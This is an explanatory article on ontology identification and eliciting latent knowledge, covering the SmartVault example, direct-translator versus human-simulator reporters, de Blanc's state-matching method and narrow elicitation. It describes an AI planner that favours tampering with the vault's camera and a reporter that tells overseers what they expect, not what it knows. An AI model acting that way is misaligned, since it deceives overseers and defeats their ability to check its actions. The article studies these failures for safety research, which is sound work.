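# Ontology identification: asking a superhuman model about human concepts it may not use

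## The problem: a model that predicts more than its questioners understand

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of a model of the world correspond to the concepts people use when they ask about it. An ontology is the set of concepts or variables that a person or machine uses to represent things. A person's ontology includes rooms, robbers and diamonds. A machine-learning model that was not programmed with those concepts may represent the same scene in other terms. An ontology mismatch occurs when the two sets of terms don't correspond in any simple way. The problem matters for AI safety because a model can predict events very well while people have no obvious place to look in it for the answer to an ordinary question, such as whether an object is still where its owner left it.

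Much of the discussion starts from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report is about how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot observe. An overseer here is the person who judges the model's answers, alone or with AI assistants. The general problem is known as ELK, and most of the report is about one part of it, ontology identification.

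### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (devices that move or switch things). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI's main component is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then scores many action sequences with these two models and executes the one whose predicted video is rated highest.

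Nobody has to understand the plan for this to work, which is both the design's attraction and its weakness. Suppose a long, incomprehensible sequence of actions ends with a fake in the diamond's place, or with a picture in front of the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The forecast video for such a plan shows a diamond on its pedestal, and the forecast is correct because the camera will show exactly that. The raters approve, and the search may well select this plan over one that guards the real diamond at some risk of visible failure.

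The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, since a sophisticated enough plan could defeat all the sensors together. They count even a guard who walks into the room to look as one more sensor, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. They also think it is dangerous for people to need more and more sensors to protect them from their own security system. Refusing to build planners of this kind would avoid the problem, but if such planners turn out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

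One reason for hope is that the predictor's computation already uses the missing information. To forecast correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has covered the lens, the predictor has to take the covering into account somehow. Christiano and colleagues say in this sense that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on informal tests, such as whether some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and whether the model's forecasts are better because of it. If overseers could extract just one such fact from the predictor, whether the video shows what is really happening in the room, a "no" would be enough for them to reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked.

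### What a reporter might compute

The reporter, a second output attached to the predictor, is supposed to extract the fact. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The reporter can't be trained directly on the hard cases, because people would often label them wrongly. The natural first attempt is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including some clumsy and obvious tampering. People answer questions about these easy episodes and the reporter trains on their answers, in the hope that it will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

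To see how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. It also includes the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. A variable may be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on one wire. It is easy to work from causes to effects by drawing values for the variables that no arrow points to and then following the arrows. Inference goes from observations to their probable causes, which can take an enormous amount of computation.

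The SmartVault's predictor sets the footage so far and the action sequence to their known values, computes probabilities for the values of all the other variables, and uses these to forecast the rest of the footage. In this picture, a human overseer also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. The overseer watches the video, reviews the actions, infers what probably happened, and answers questions using the relevant variables.

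A reporter could produce its answers in at least two ways. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables, which represent what is happening both on and off camera, into the human's variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then answers with the human's description that covers that location. The human simulator takes from the predictor only the footage so far, the actions and the forecast video. It then runs the human's inference on these and answers with the conclusion.

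An example with invented numbers shows how the direct translator and the human simulator differ. Suppose the overseer thinks a theft is 10 per cent likely, and that the camera would still show a diamond after only one theft in a hundred. If there is no theft, the camera certainly shows one. On seeing a diamond in the forecast video, the overseer compares 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for theft with 0.9 for no theft, and puts the chance of a theft at about one in 900. The predictor has a variable for a command, buried in the action sequence, that feeds a stored picture to the camera, and another for a hatch through which the diamond leaves. It assigns a probability near 1 to the camera showing a diamond and, say, 0.05 to the diamond being in the room. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

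The two reporters agree on the easy episodes used for training, so they get identical scores, and the scores don't determine which one training will produce. If training produces the human simulator, the owner still has the original problem, because the search will again favour any plan that would fool a person.

Christiano and colleagues concede that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net, but they argue that a model could plausibly use this sort of inference to reason about at least some parts of the world some of the time. They also argue that it would be strange for a training method to succeed on a messy predictor but fail on a clean one in which the honest answer is so easy to describe. They acknowledge that they cannot specify the translating functions in general, or even show that such functions must exist.

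### Builder, breaker and the worst case

The argument above follows a procedure that ARC uses throughout, a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", who are often the same researcher in two roles. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works and how people label the data. The builder states what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

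A wrong answer counts as a win for the breaker only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model had the means to do better. The fake diamond example clearly meets these conditions. The predictor can forecast what people will say about diamonds and rooms, and its correct forecast of the video relies on the fact that a fake has replaced the diamond, so it has everything it needs to answer correctly.

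A single possible world in which a strategy fails is enough to reject it, however improbable that world is. Christiano and colleagues accept this strict standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, when models surpass people in important domains, with little warning and little time to replace it. They also accept it because researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and can study failures that current models are too weak to exhibit.

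A reader may find the resulting counterexamples contrived, and Astral Codex Ten grants that many of them will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre". A successful counterexample shows that the builder has no general argument for the strategy, but it is poor evidence about whether the strategy would work on the models people actually train. Christiano and colleagues take seriously the possibility that training on easy questions will be good enough in practice. They were also unsure whether their own standard was attainable, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

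A solution must also be competitive, meaning that it takes little more computation than training the same model without the safety method. The formal version starts from an "unaligned benchmark", a model M with an architecture, a training procedure and a loss ℒ (a measure of its errors that training minimizes). The builder has to supply a modified model M⁺ that can also answer questions. M⁺ should take a similar amount of computation to train and a similar time to run. It should reach a similar ℒ when nobody is asking it anything and, when asked, never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs.

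This requirement matters economically because, as with the vault, people under commercial pressure will skip a safe method that costs far more than the unsafe one. The outcome of several arguments about ELK also depends on it. Overseers with an unlimited budget could keep studying the world until they understood whatever the predictor's forecasts depend on, and for many questions the problem would disappear.

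### Stronger overseers, and the other half of ELK

Two proposals for making overseers stronger were already well known when ARC took up the problem. Amplification splits a hard question into parts for AI assistants to answer, so that a person who combines their answers can judge more than a person working alone. Training new assistants on the results and repeating the process should, if all goes well, let the overseer judge harder questions with each round. Debate trains two AIs to argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, normally a person. Its proponents hope that a judge who could not have found the answer unaided can still tell which case survives criticism.

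Christiano and colleagues argue that ELK would remain unsolved even if such methods worked as intended. They divide the remaining problem into two main parts. The first, "ontology identification", is the case in which the predictor only does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, so the whole difficulty is finding the correspondence. The second, "learned optimization", concerns predictors that themselves learn or pursue goals. Such a predictor might train faster models of its own for important parts of the world, or acquire goal-directed habits of reasoning, and the reporter would then have to deal with a second opaque learner inside the predictor.

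The boundary between the two is loose. Christiano and colleagues call them "genres of counterexamples" and distrust research that assumes one away to work on the other. They were also unsure how much of the remaining difficulty of ELK was ontology identification, and said it might be 50 per cent or 5 per cent.

### Where the problem came from

The underlying worry is about ten years older than ARC's report and began as a question about an agent's goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of one model of the world, and asks what happens when the agent replaces that model with a better one. In de Blanc's example, an agent that uses classical physics must keep a region of space at a given temperature, defined as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no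 atoms, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and suggested resolving it with a map between the old model and the new one.

He was writing at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and researchers there continued to work on the question. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed "Ontology Identification" among the open technical problems in MIRI's research agenda. They imagined scoring a system by how much diamond its actions leave in the environment, with diamond defined by its atomic structure. If the model of that environment is an arbitrary computer program, someone has to find what represents atoms in the program. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a longer treatment by Soares, a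 study of agents that must learn about, and pursue goals in, a universe that contains them.

The diamond became a standard example. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks how one would specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. It was published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, where a companion page, *Ontology identification problem*, separates two kinds of ignorance that could make the attempt fail. The designers might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they might know this and still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's internal model. The SmartVault's owner has the second kind of ignorance. The same page describes an early problem similar to the one with the vault's camera, in which an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds arranges for something to seize its webcam and show it some.

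Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) call de Blanc's paper the first write-up of the problem they know of, and ask readers who find ELK important to give MIRI's researchers significant credit for it. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC's version of the problem concerns a model trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, whereas de Blanc's concerned an agent that changes its mind about physics. Christiano and colleagues would also be content with correct answers in cases as plain as a missing diamond, whereas earlier writers often wanted a translation robust enough to judge borderline cases and very unfamiliar futures.

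## How a model's concepts can differ from human ones, and which questions still have an answer

How hard it is to translate a model's concepts into human ones depends on how the two differ. If a predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translation is easy, because a diamond's location is a simple function of what is at those points. Christiano and colleagues also consider harder mismatches, though they doubt that the first one most people would think of will occur.

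### Lower-level, higher-level and messy concepts

The most familiar mismatch is in physics. People think about solid objects and fluids, while an AI might represent only atoms and empty space. Or people might use the standard model, the current theory of elementary particles, while the AI represents everything as vibrating strings. In both cases the model's concepts are lower-level than the human ones, and a diamond is a pattern in whatever the model represents. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful and a source of simple test cases, but they think such a mismatch is unlikely. If a model did discover a deeper physics, they suspect that ordinary science, helped by AI, might discover it more efficiently than gradient descent, since science can track how new structures give rise to old ones. They also think the right translation between the model's concepts and human ones would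 be relatively easy to identify.

A model could also use concepts at a higher level than human ones. For example, a system might forecast decades of social change from laws about how ideas spread, with no variable for what any individual believes or wants. It should still predict well what individuals will say, so it must be possible to translate its laws into statements about individuals. But if someone asks whether a particular person is content, the closest thing to an answer in the model may be a forecast of that person's words. Training could then easily produce a human simulator, because the direct translator would have to do much more to convert the model's concepts into human ones.

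Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mismatch too messy to describe as a difference of level. A model's beliefs about the world might be tangled up with its rules of thumb about how to think. It might reason directly from a web of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. They admit that such models are hard to illustrate because people lack the language to describe them, so they point to large language models instead. Researchers who look inside one recognize some of its structures and computations but not many others. The rest may be ordinary human concepts that nobody has located yet. It may also include reasoning with no short explanation in human terms, which could become more common as models surpass human abilities. People would then find it harder to tell whether a model's words express its own conclusions or only predict what a person would say.

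This was a conjecture in 2021, and Christiano and colleagues also considered the optimistic alternative plausible. If the conjecture is right, researchers need a general test for recognizing a correct translation, because nobody can write one down for a messy mismatch, even in outline. With a physical mismatch, people can at least say what a correct translation would look like, since a diamond, for example, is a certain arrangement of carbon atoms.

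### Matching states that behave alike

One possible test compares how the concepts behave and ignores what they mean. De Blanc used such a test to build the map that translates an agent's goal from its old model to its new one. An agent would not need a map if its goal were about its own sensor readings or reward signal, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

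His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probabilities depend on that next state. The goal is a utility function that assigns a number to each state of the old model. To value a state of the new model, the agent uses a map φ to turn it into a probability distribution over old states, then averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

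To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, called ψ here. He wants each model to be able to simulate the other, a property that computer scientists call bisimulation. The agent starts from a state in the new model, translates it with φ, works out in the old model what an action would do, and translates the result back with ψ. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when the models swap roles, and the translated states should also predict the right observations. As he describes it, the best pair of maps is the one that makes this total smallest:

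Σₐ [D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. Tᵃ is the table of transition probabilities for action a, and A is the table of observation probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over all states. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse prediction of the first.

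De Blanc tried this on an agent that can step left or right in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five places. De Blanc searched for the maps by starting from random values and making small changes that improved the score, and he kept the best of ten runs. In that result, the new left end corresponds to the old left end and the new right end to the old right end. The new second place corresponds to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, while the new middle place is split almost equally between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

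The two models simulate each other only roughly. If the agent is in the middle of the new model's five places and steps right, it must land in the fourth. In the old model, it starts from the second or third place, so the step takes it to the third place or the right end. Multiplying out the published matrices shows that, after translation back, the fourth place gets a probability of only about 0.36, while the right end gets about 0.50. The goal still translates correctly because the right end has its own sensor reading, so any map that gets the observations right will match the two right ends.

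De Blanc's criterion fails for the owner of the SmartVault, because a missing diamond may look exactly like a present one. Suppose the old model is that of the overseer in the earlier example, who expects to see a diamond on camera after one theft in a hundred, and always when there has been no theft. The new model contains a state in which a thief has taken the diamond and the camera shows a stored picture. If φ translates that state as "stolen", the observation term adds a penalty of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. If φ translates it as "not stolen", the penalty is zero. Christiano and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. When someone has tampered with the sensors so that one state looks to people like another, the map that treats the two as the same scores best, because it reproduces what people expect to see. De Blanc rejected goals about sensor readings, but his criterion produces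 such a goal here.

De Blanc did not claim to have a method that works in the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues say their objection probably would not surprise him. He called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He also left open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when states vary continuously.

### What human concepts point to

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth approaches the problem from the person's side. He argues that what people value depends mostly on latent variables, the things in their model of the world that they infer rather than observe. People care about trees and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how things really are, even if they never find out. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago, for example, may still hope that the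 friend is happy.

Wentworth represents the person as an ideal reasoner who has a causal model of the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. An AI that tries to learn even this simplified person's utility function can get it wrong. Suppose the AI shows the person pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A few pictures contain news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. In other worlds the killings are just as bad but don't appear in the pictures, so the person ranks those worlds higher. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

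Asking people to rank the AI's actions directly would not solve this. People can't work out all the consequences of an action, and their models of the world may be unable to represent it. Someone from a premodern society, for example, would lack the concepts needed to judge a programme of genetic engineering. Watching what people do is not enough either, because a person may value the happiness of strangers they will never affect.

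The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. Wentworth is optimistic about some concepts, such as trees. Trees resemble one another, so examining one tells an observer something about the rest, and even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice this pattern and use it for prediction. But some human concepts correspond to nothing. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, the AI has no state of the world to aim for. Adopting the person's model would make the AI predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but the person's goal may be undefined in a better one.

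Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as ontology identification. The ghost example also shows why a general solution might have to do more than find correspondences. A person who stops believing in ghosts might stop caring about the dead, or might start caring about how the living remember them. The better model doesn't determine which the person ought to do, because that depends on what mattered to them in the first place.

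### Which questions have a definite answer

Christiano and colleagues respond by limiting the problem to what they call narrow elicitation, in which a model has to answer only questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. The model doesn't have to explain new concepts, and it may leave out important events that people have no way to ask about. For example, a thief who quickly swaps a diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it, but if someone replaces its atoms with other carbon atoms one at a time over many years, it is much less clear whether the diamond has been stolen. Neither answer in the second case would count as a failure of the method.

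Christiano and colleagues separate clear cases from unclear ones by asking why things look the way they do. Suppose a camera shows healthy people going about their lives. The ordinary explanation is that healthy people are there and the camera works. But the camera might be pointed at a film, or the people might be automata or actors. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone has worked to make it look that way. The model only needs to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others. When the scene is faked, its answer needn't describe the deception and could even attribute the scene to chance, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation.

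They test this on several borderline cases. In one, a person asks whether a chair is the one she was sitting on a minute ago, but the model represents only physical fields that change constantly. It should still answer yes in normal circumstances, because the chair's persistence is part of her explanation of why it looks the same. If someone had replaced the chair with an identical one at 7:05, it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. It would also be false if someone had replaced the chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. The model doesn't need to settle whether that would still be the same chair, a question philosophers have argued about for centuries using a ship whose planks are all replaced.

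If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate, there may be no definite answer to whether the object counts as a strawberry. A person can instead ask how it got there. If it came from a strawberry plant, the person can ask where that plant came from, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, when there is no doubt about what counts as a strawberry plant. An AI that assembled the object from atoms can't truthfully give this history. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with teaching a system to classify arrangements of atoms as strawberries, which would require a decision about every borderline arrangement.

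The test is less clear when the human theory is wrong. Imagine overseers who believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, and a model that represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the model should answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner instead used the guest list to find and poison those ten people, the model should answer that miasma was not the cause, even though the overseers would infer that it was. Christiano and colleagues say they would like the model to answer this way, but they wouldn't accept a case about miasma as a counterexample to a training method, because they think the concept isn't defined well enough for such questions to have unambiguous answers.

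The remaining case concerns tiny machines in the neurons of a man named Bob. When someone asks Bob for a number between one and ten, he says seven because a machine has nudged one of his neurons. The model may put this down to chance, since nobody has a better explanation for such choices. When someone asks him for the capital of France, he says Paris. The usual explanation is that he learned this at school and is answering honestly. That explanation is definitely wrong if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have recalled the answer and has worked it out for him. The questions differ because only the second answer has a common explanation that could turn out to be false. A reporter therefore has to represent the explanations people would give as well as the facts, and the miasma case shows how uncertain its task becomes when those explanations are poor.

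### Would narrow answers be enough?

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy a powerful AI safely, without the AI needing to answer much harder questions, such as which forms of life have moral value. They argue that people could put off the difficult decisions and ask the AI to keep them safe and let them grow wiser. In a future that is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy, so if this has become a borderline question, something has already gone wrong. This claim is less convincing for a patient who wants a device to replace failing neurons, since that patient would willingly become a borderline case.

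They sketch how such limited answers could still guide decisions about the distant future. A person considers the versions of herself who might exist tomorrow, depending on what the AI does today, and asks the AI ordinary questions about them. If one has eaten and another has missed a meal, she would, other things being equal, rather leave further decisions to the one who has eaten. That future self chooses a delegate for the following day in a similar way, and so on through a long series. Delegates late in the series may have learned enough to judge questions that nobody can answer today. The AI acts today on its prediction of what the last delegate would prefer.

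Christiano and colleagues think it would be enough for the AI to keep people safe and acquire resources for them to use once they have decided what they want, without predicting the opinions of such distant people in detail. This assumes, among other things, that an AI can protect people fairly easily while it competes for influence, and that people are willing to wait. Small errors of judgement could also accumulate along the series. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

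The more serious gap is subtle manipulation. Suppose someone who wants as many paperclips as possible in the world designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years later a viewer decides to devote her life to making them. She never sees anything wrong. Christiano and colleagues admit that a narrow reporter would miss this, because it treats whatever people can't explain as noise, including a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. They also doubt that the methods they explore could support a more ambitious reporter that would catch it.

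Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for manipulation by comparing possible futures. Before watching an advertisement, the viewer would have had no strong preference among many different ones. If almost all the versions of her who watched other advertisements think a world full of paperclips is a bad outcome, the one who disagrees probably shouldn't decide for the rest. But this comparison can mislead when the unusual conditions are the good ones. If most mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad while ordinary air kept them sane, comparing all these atmospheres would favour the conclusions of the mad majority. To avoid this, they would add a preference for conditions like those to which people are adapted. They call the whole approach a best guess. It would require an AI to answer questions about events that never happen, which may be harder than narrow elicitation itself.

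### Extending a concept without knowing its purpose

Even a narrow reporter has to go beyond the cases that people can label. According to one argument, no automatic method could do this with a guarantee of safety without already having information about what people value. Suppose a method starts from correct answers to easy cases of one question, such as whether a diamond is in a vault, and produces a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no and correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy ones. Someone could add the new cases to the training data, train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and run the method again. If every round succeeds, the process can stop only when it has covered every case, however strange.

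Such an outcome would be surprising, because extending a concept to a strange case often means making a decision about it. Suppose a machine can rebuild things as their mirror images. A mirror-image diamond would probably satisfy its owner, but a mirror-image dog might pass every examination and then starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. Even someone who had never heard of this danger would not want a system to call the dog "healthy" just because it had been harmless to call the diamond "in the vault". The method seems to need information about what people want from diamonds and dogs, both to know which changes matter and to stop before it reaches the difficult cases, but its training data contained only plain factual answers.

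The argument does not prove that such methods are impossible. It requires reporters that never wrongly answer yes, although they may wrongly answer no. If each round had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of adding only correct answers, the chance that a thousand rounds all succeed would be about 37 per cent. Each round might also add less than the one before. A method that first covers 50 per cent of all cases, then adds 10 percentage points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, never covers more than 70 per cent. The argument also assumes that there is always another predictor whose internal computation contains what the next extension needs.

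It also assumes that every case has a true answer. Narrow elicitation drops this assumption, so a reporter could mark hard cases as ambiguous, such as whether the owner still has the same diamond after a machine has taken it apart and rebuilt it atom by atom. A planner can then look for a plan that clearly leaves the diamond where it is. Many other cases have a clear answer but people can't label them, as when a thief leaves a convincing fake, and these are the cases the owner needs the reporter for.

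Defenders of the argument can answer that deciding what to mark as ambiguous is the original difficulty again, since nothing in the training data shows that mirror images are especially dangerous for dogs. But a reporter doesn't have to draw this line exactly. If it refuses to answer in too many cases, the owner loses some good plans but keeps the diamond. The drawback is that a system that rejects every unfamiliar plan will do worse than a less cautious rival. Guessing in ambiguous cases is more dangerous. If the reporter guessed that diamond dust on the floor counts as a diamond in the vault, the search might choose a plan that grinds the diamond up.

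## Why translating a concept is harder than computing an answer

A question with a clear answer can still be hard for an overseer to settle. Often it takes too much work, and amplification and debate are ways to help people do that work. Ontology identification concerns questions where a model has already done the work but the overseer can't read the result. It helps to compare five kinds of question by who can settle them.

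### Five kinds of question

Observation alone is enough to check some answers. If the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond at noon, the vault's owner can look at the screen at noon. Training checks the predictor in much the same way, by comparing each forecast with the footage that follows.

Other questions are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a factor of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 divisions, but confirming that 89 and 97 are its factors takes one multiplication. For suitably chosen numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method finds the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but multiplying them is still quick. An overseer can therefore accept a far more capable system's answer to such a question without trusting the system or knowing how it works.

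A long calculation may have no such shortcut. To check the total of a million entries in a ledger, one person would have to add them all again, which might take months. But a thousand people could each add a thousand entries, and one more could add the subtotals. Amplification and debate suit questions like this, where each step is small enough for a person to judge. Complexity theory gives some idea of how much a judge with limited time can check this way.

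Some questions also have definite answers that neither the overseer nor the predictor can find. For example, anyone with the key could read a message in a strong cipher in seconds, but neither of them has a practical way to find the key. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a case could defeat the direct translator as well as the human simulator. A reporter that reports it can't read the message withholds nothing, because the model has no knowledge of the meaning to elicit. A person who writes a text and encrypts it knows what it says, even though an identical person who sees only the encrypted version could spend a lifetime trying to read it and fail.

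The owner who asks whether her diamond is still in the room has a different problem, because the predictor has already inferred what happened, in its own terms, in order to forecast the footage. She can rerun the computation as often as she likes, or have one clerk do each multiplication and another check it. Suppose they all agree that unit 4,017 in the network has the value 0.93. She now knows almost for certain what the model computed, but not whether 0.93 means the diamond is still there. Dividing the work into smaller steps won't help, because each step is correct arithmetic that isn't about diamonds in any way she can recognize.

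*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between computation and understanding. It represents the world as a diagram of causes and effects that also includes an agent's decisions and its training objective. A variable is observable to someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. The variables that matter for this problem are those that are latent for the person asking the question.

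Friedl and colleagues describe several ways in which an AI could know more than a person about a latent variable. The AI may have an extra instrument. Neptune was latent for astronomers who had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The AI may also have a better model of the world. If a drone streams its laser scans to a human operator, both have the same data, but the operator may be unable to interpret the points while the drone's AI can tell how far away an object is. Finally, the AI may simply be better at calculating from the same model. Friedl and colleagues exclude this last possibility by assuming that everyone makes the best possible use of the model they have. The problem remains difficult even under this assumption, where nobody lacks computing power.

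The difficulty appears in the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can reward correct answers about temperature because they have the measurements. They have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't check answers about it, and the training objective can't directly reward the correct ones.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

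In a 2020 essay, Christiano had already drawn a simpler distinction, between accessible and inaccessible information. Under his informal definition, a fact is accessible if people can check it themselves, perhaps with the help of other accessible facts, or if a model that has learned to give checkable facts also reports this one correctly. Everything else is inaccessible. People can find out what Alice will say by waiting for her to speak, but they can't check what she is thinking. Similarly, they can check the figure on a bank statement more easily than how much money they really have. The factors of 8,633 and the total of the ledger are both accessible because people can check them with arithmetic.

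Generalizing from a model's other answers is less reliable when the task is to translate a concept. A model that predicts tomorrow well may also predict next month well, because both use much the same knowledge, though Christiano was unsure even of this. He thought a good model of Alice's behaviour was unlikely to describe her thoughts spontaneously, because it would need extra machinery to put its internal variables into words. Even if a model did report her thoughts correctly, people who couldn't check the report couldn't tell it from a plausible mistake.

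*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, and it then forecasts them accurately many days ahead. They can check the forecasts by observing the planets, but it is much less clear how they would find out whether something in the network amounts to a planet's mass or to a force between two bodies. They might not even think to ask, whereas the owner of the vault knows what her question is.

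Christiano feared that people who relied only on facts they could check would lose out to AI systems that could also use facts people couldn't check. He compared them to a company that makes every decision by running experiments on easily measured quantities. Its software would become impossible to maintain and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because the measurements would capture neither problem.

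### Two variables and one camera

A predictor's forecasts may reveal little about what its variables mean, as a constructed example far smaller than any real predictor shows. Suppose the predictor has two independent true-or-false hidden variables, u and v. It has learned that u is true 90 per cent of the time, v is true 5 per cent of the time, and the camera shows a diamond whenever u or v is true. It therefore forecasts a diamond with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905. The overseer knows that the camera shows a diamond if the diamond is present or someone has tampered with the camera. One variable means "diamond present" and the other "camera tampered with", but she doesn't know which is which.

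Suppose u means that the diamond is in the room and v means that the camera has been tampered with. Then the prior probability, before anyone has seen the footage, is 90 per cent for the diamond being there and 5 per cent for tampering. If the meanings are swapped, so are these probabilities. Both readings give a 0.905 probability that the camera will show a diamond, because "or" treats its two inputs alike, so no amount of footage could favour one reading over the other. Once the camera has shown a diamond, the probability of u is 0.9 / 0.905, or about 99.4 per cent, and the probability of v is 0.05 / 0.905, or about 5.5 per cent. The owner should therefore be almost sure that she still has her diamond if u represents it, and almost sure that she doesn't if v does.

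The argument that u must be the diamond, since nobody would expect tampering 90 per cent of the time, relies on the overseer's expectations to choose the translation. The translation will be correct if those expectations are accurate, but wrong in a vault where something does tamper with the camera most of the time, which is what the owner fears. De Blanc's method of matching states has a similar weakness.

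She needs information from outside the footage to break the tie. The table gives the answer to "Is the diamond present?" under three readings.

| u | v | Camera shows a diamond | Answer if u is the diamond | Answer if v is the diamond | Answer from "u or v" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | no | no | no | no |
| true | false | yes | yes | no | yes |
| false | true | yes | no | yes | yes |
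| true | true | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose u really is the diamond. If the owner visits the room on an ordinary day, when u is true and v is false, and finds the diamond there, this one reliable label rules out v. Labels from cases in which u and v are both true or both false would not help, because the two readings agree.

An intervention can also show whether u or v stands for the diamond, if people know what the intervention does in the world. For example, the owner could remove the diamond from the room and leave the camera alone. If u stands for the diamond, u becomes false and the camera shows a diamond only 5 per cent of the time. If v stands for the diamond, v becomes false and the camera still shows one 90 per cent of the time. Intervening inside the predictor is less useful. Setting u to false there lowers the forecast from 0.905 to 0.05, but a researcher could calculate this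 from the rule without learning what u stands for.

The reporter in the last column is harder to rule out. It answers yes whenever the camera shows a diamond, just as a human simulator would if its human trusted the camera. Two true-or-false variables allow 16 rules for answering yes or no. Correct labels for the other three rows leave only two of those rules, "u" and "u or v", which disagree only when the diamond is gone and someone has tampered with the camera. People who go by the footage will label this case wrongly. In such a small world, the owner can label it correctly by staging a theft. She removes the diamond, tapes a photograph over the lens and records the answer as no.

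### Why the remedy may not reach a large model

Staging works here because u and v describe everything that can happen. In a real vault, a photograph over the lens is one of many kinds of tampering, and the owner can stage only those she understands. A reporter that learned to recognize photographs may still miss a fault in a memory chip that makes the camera repeat an old picture.

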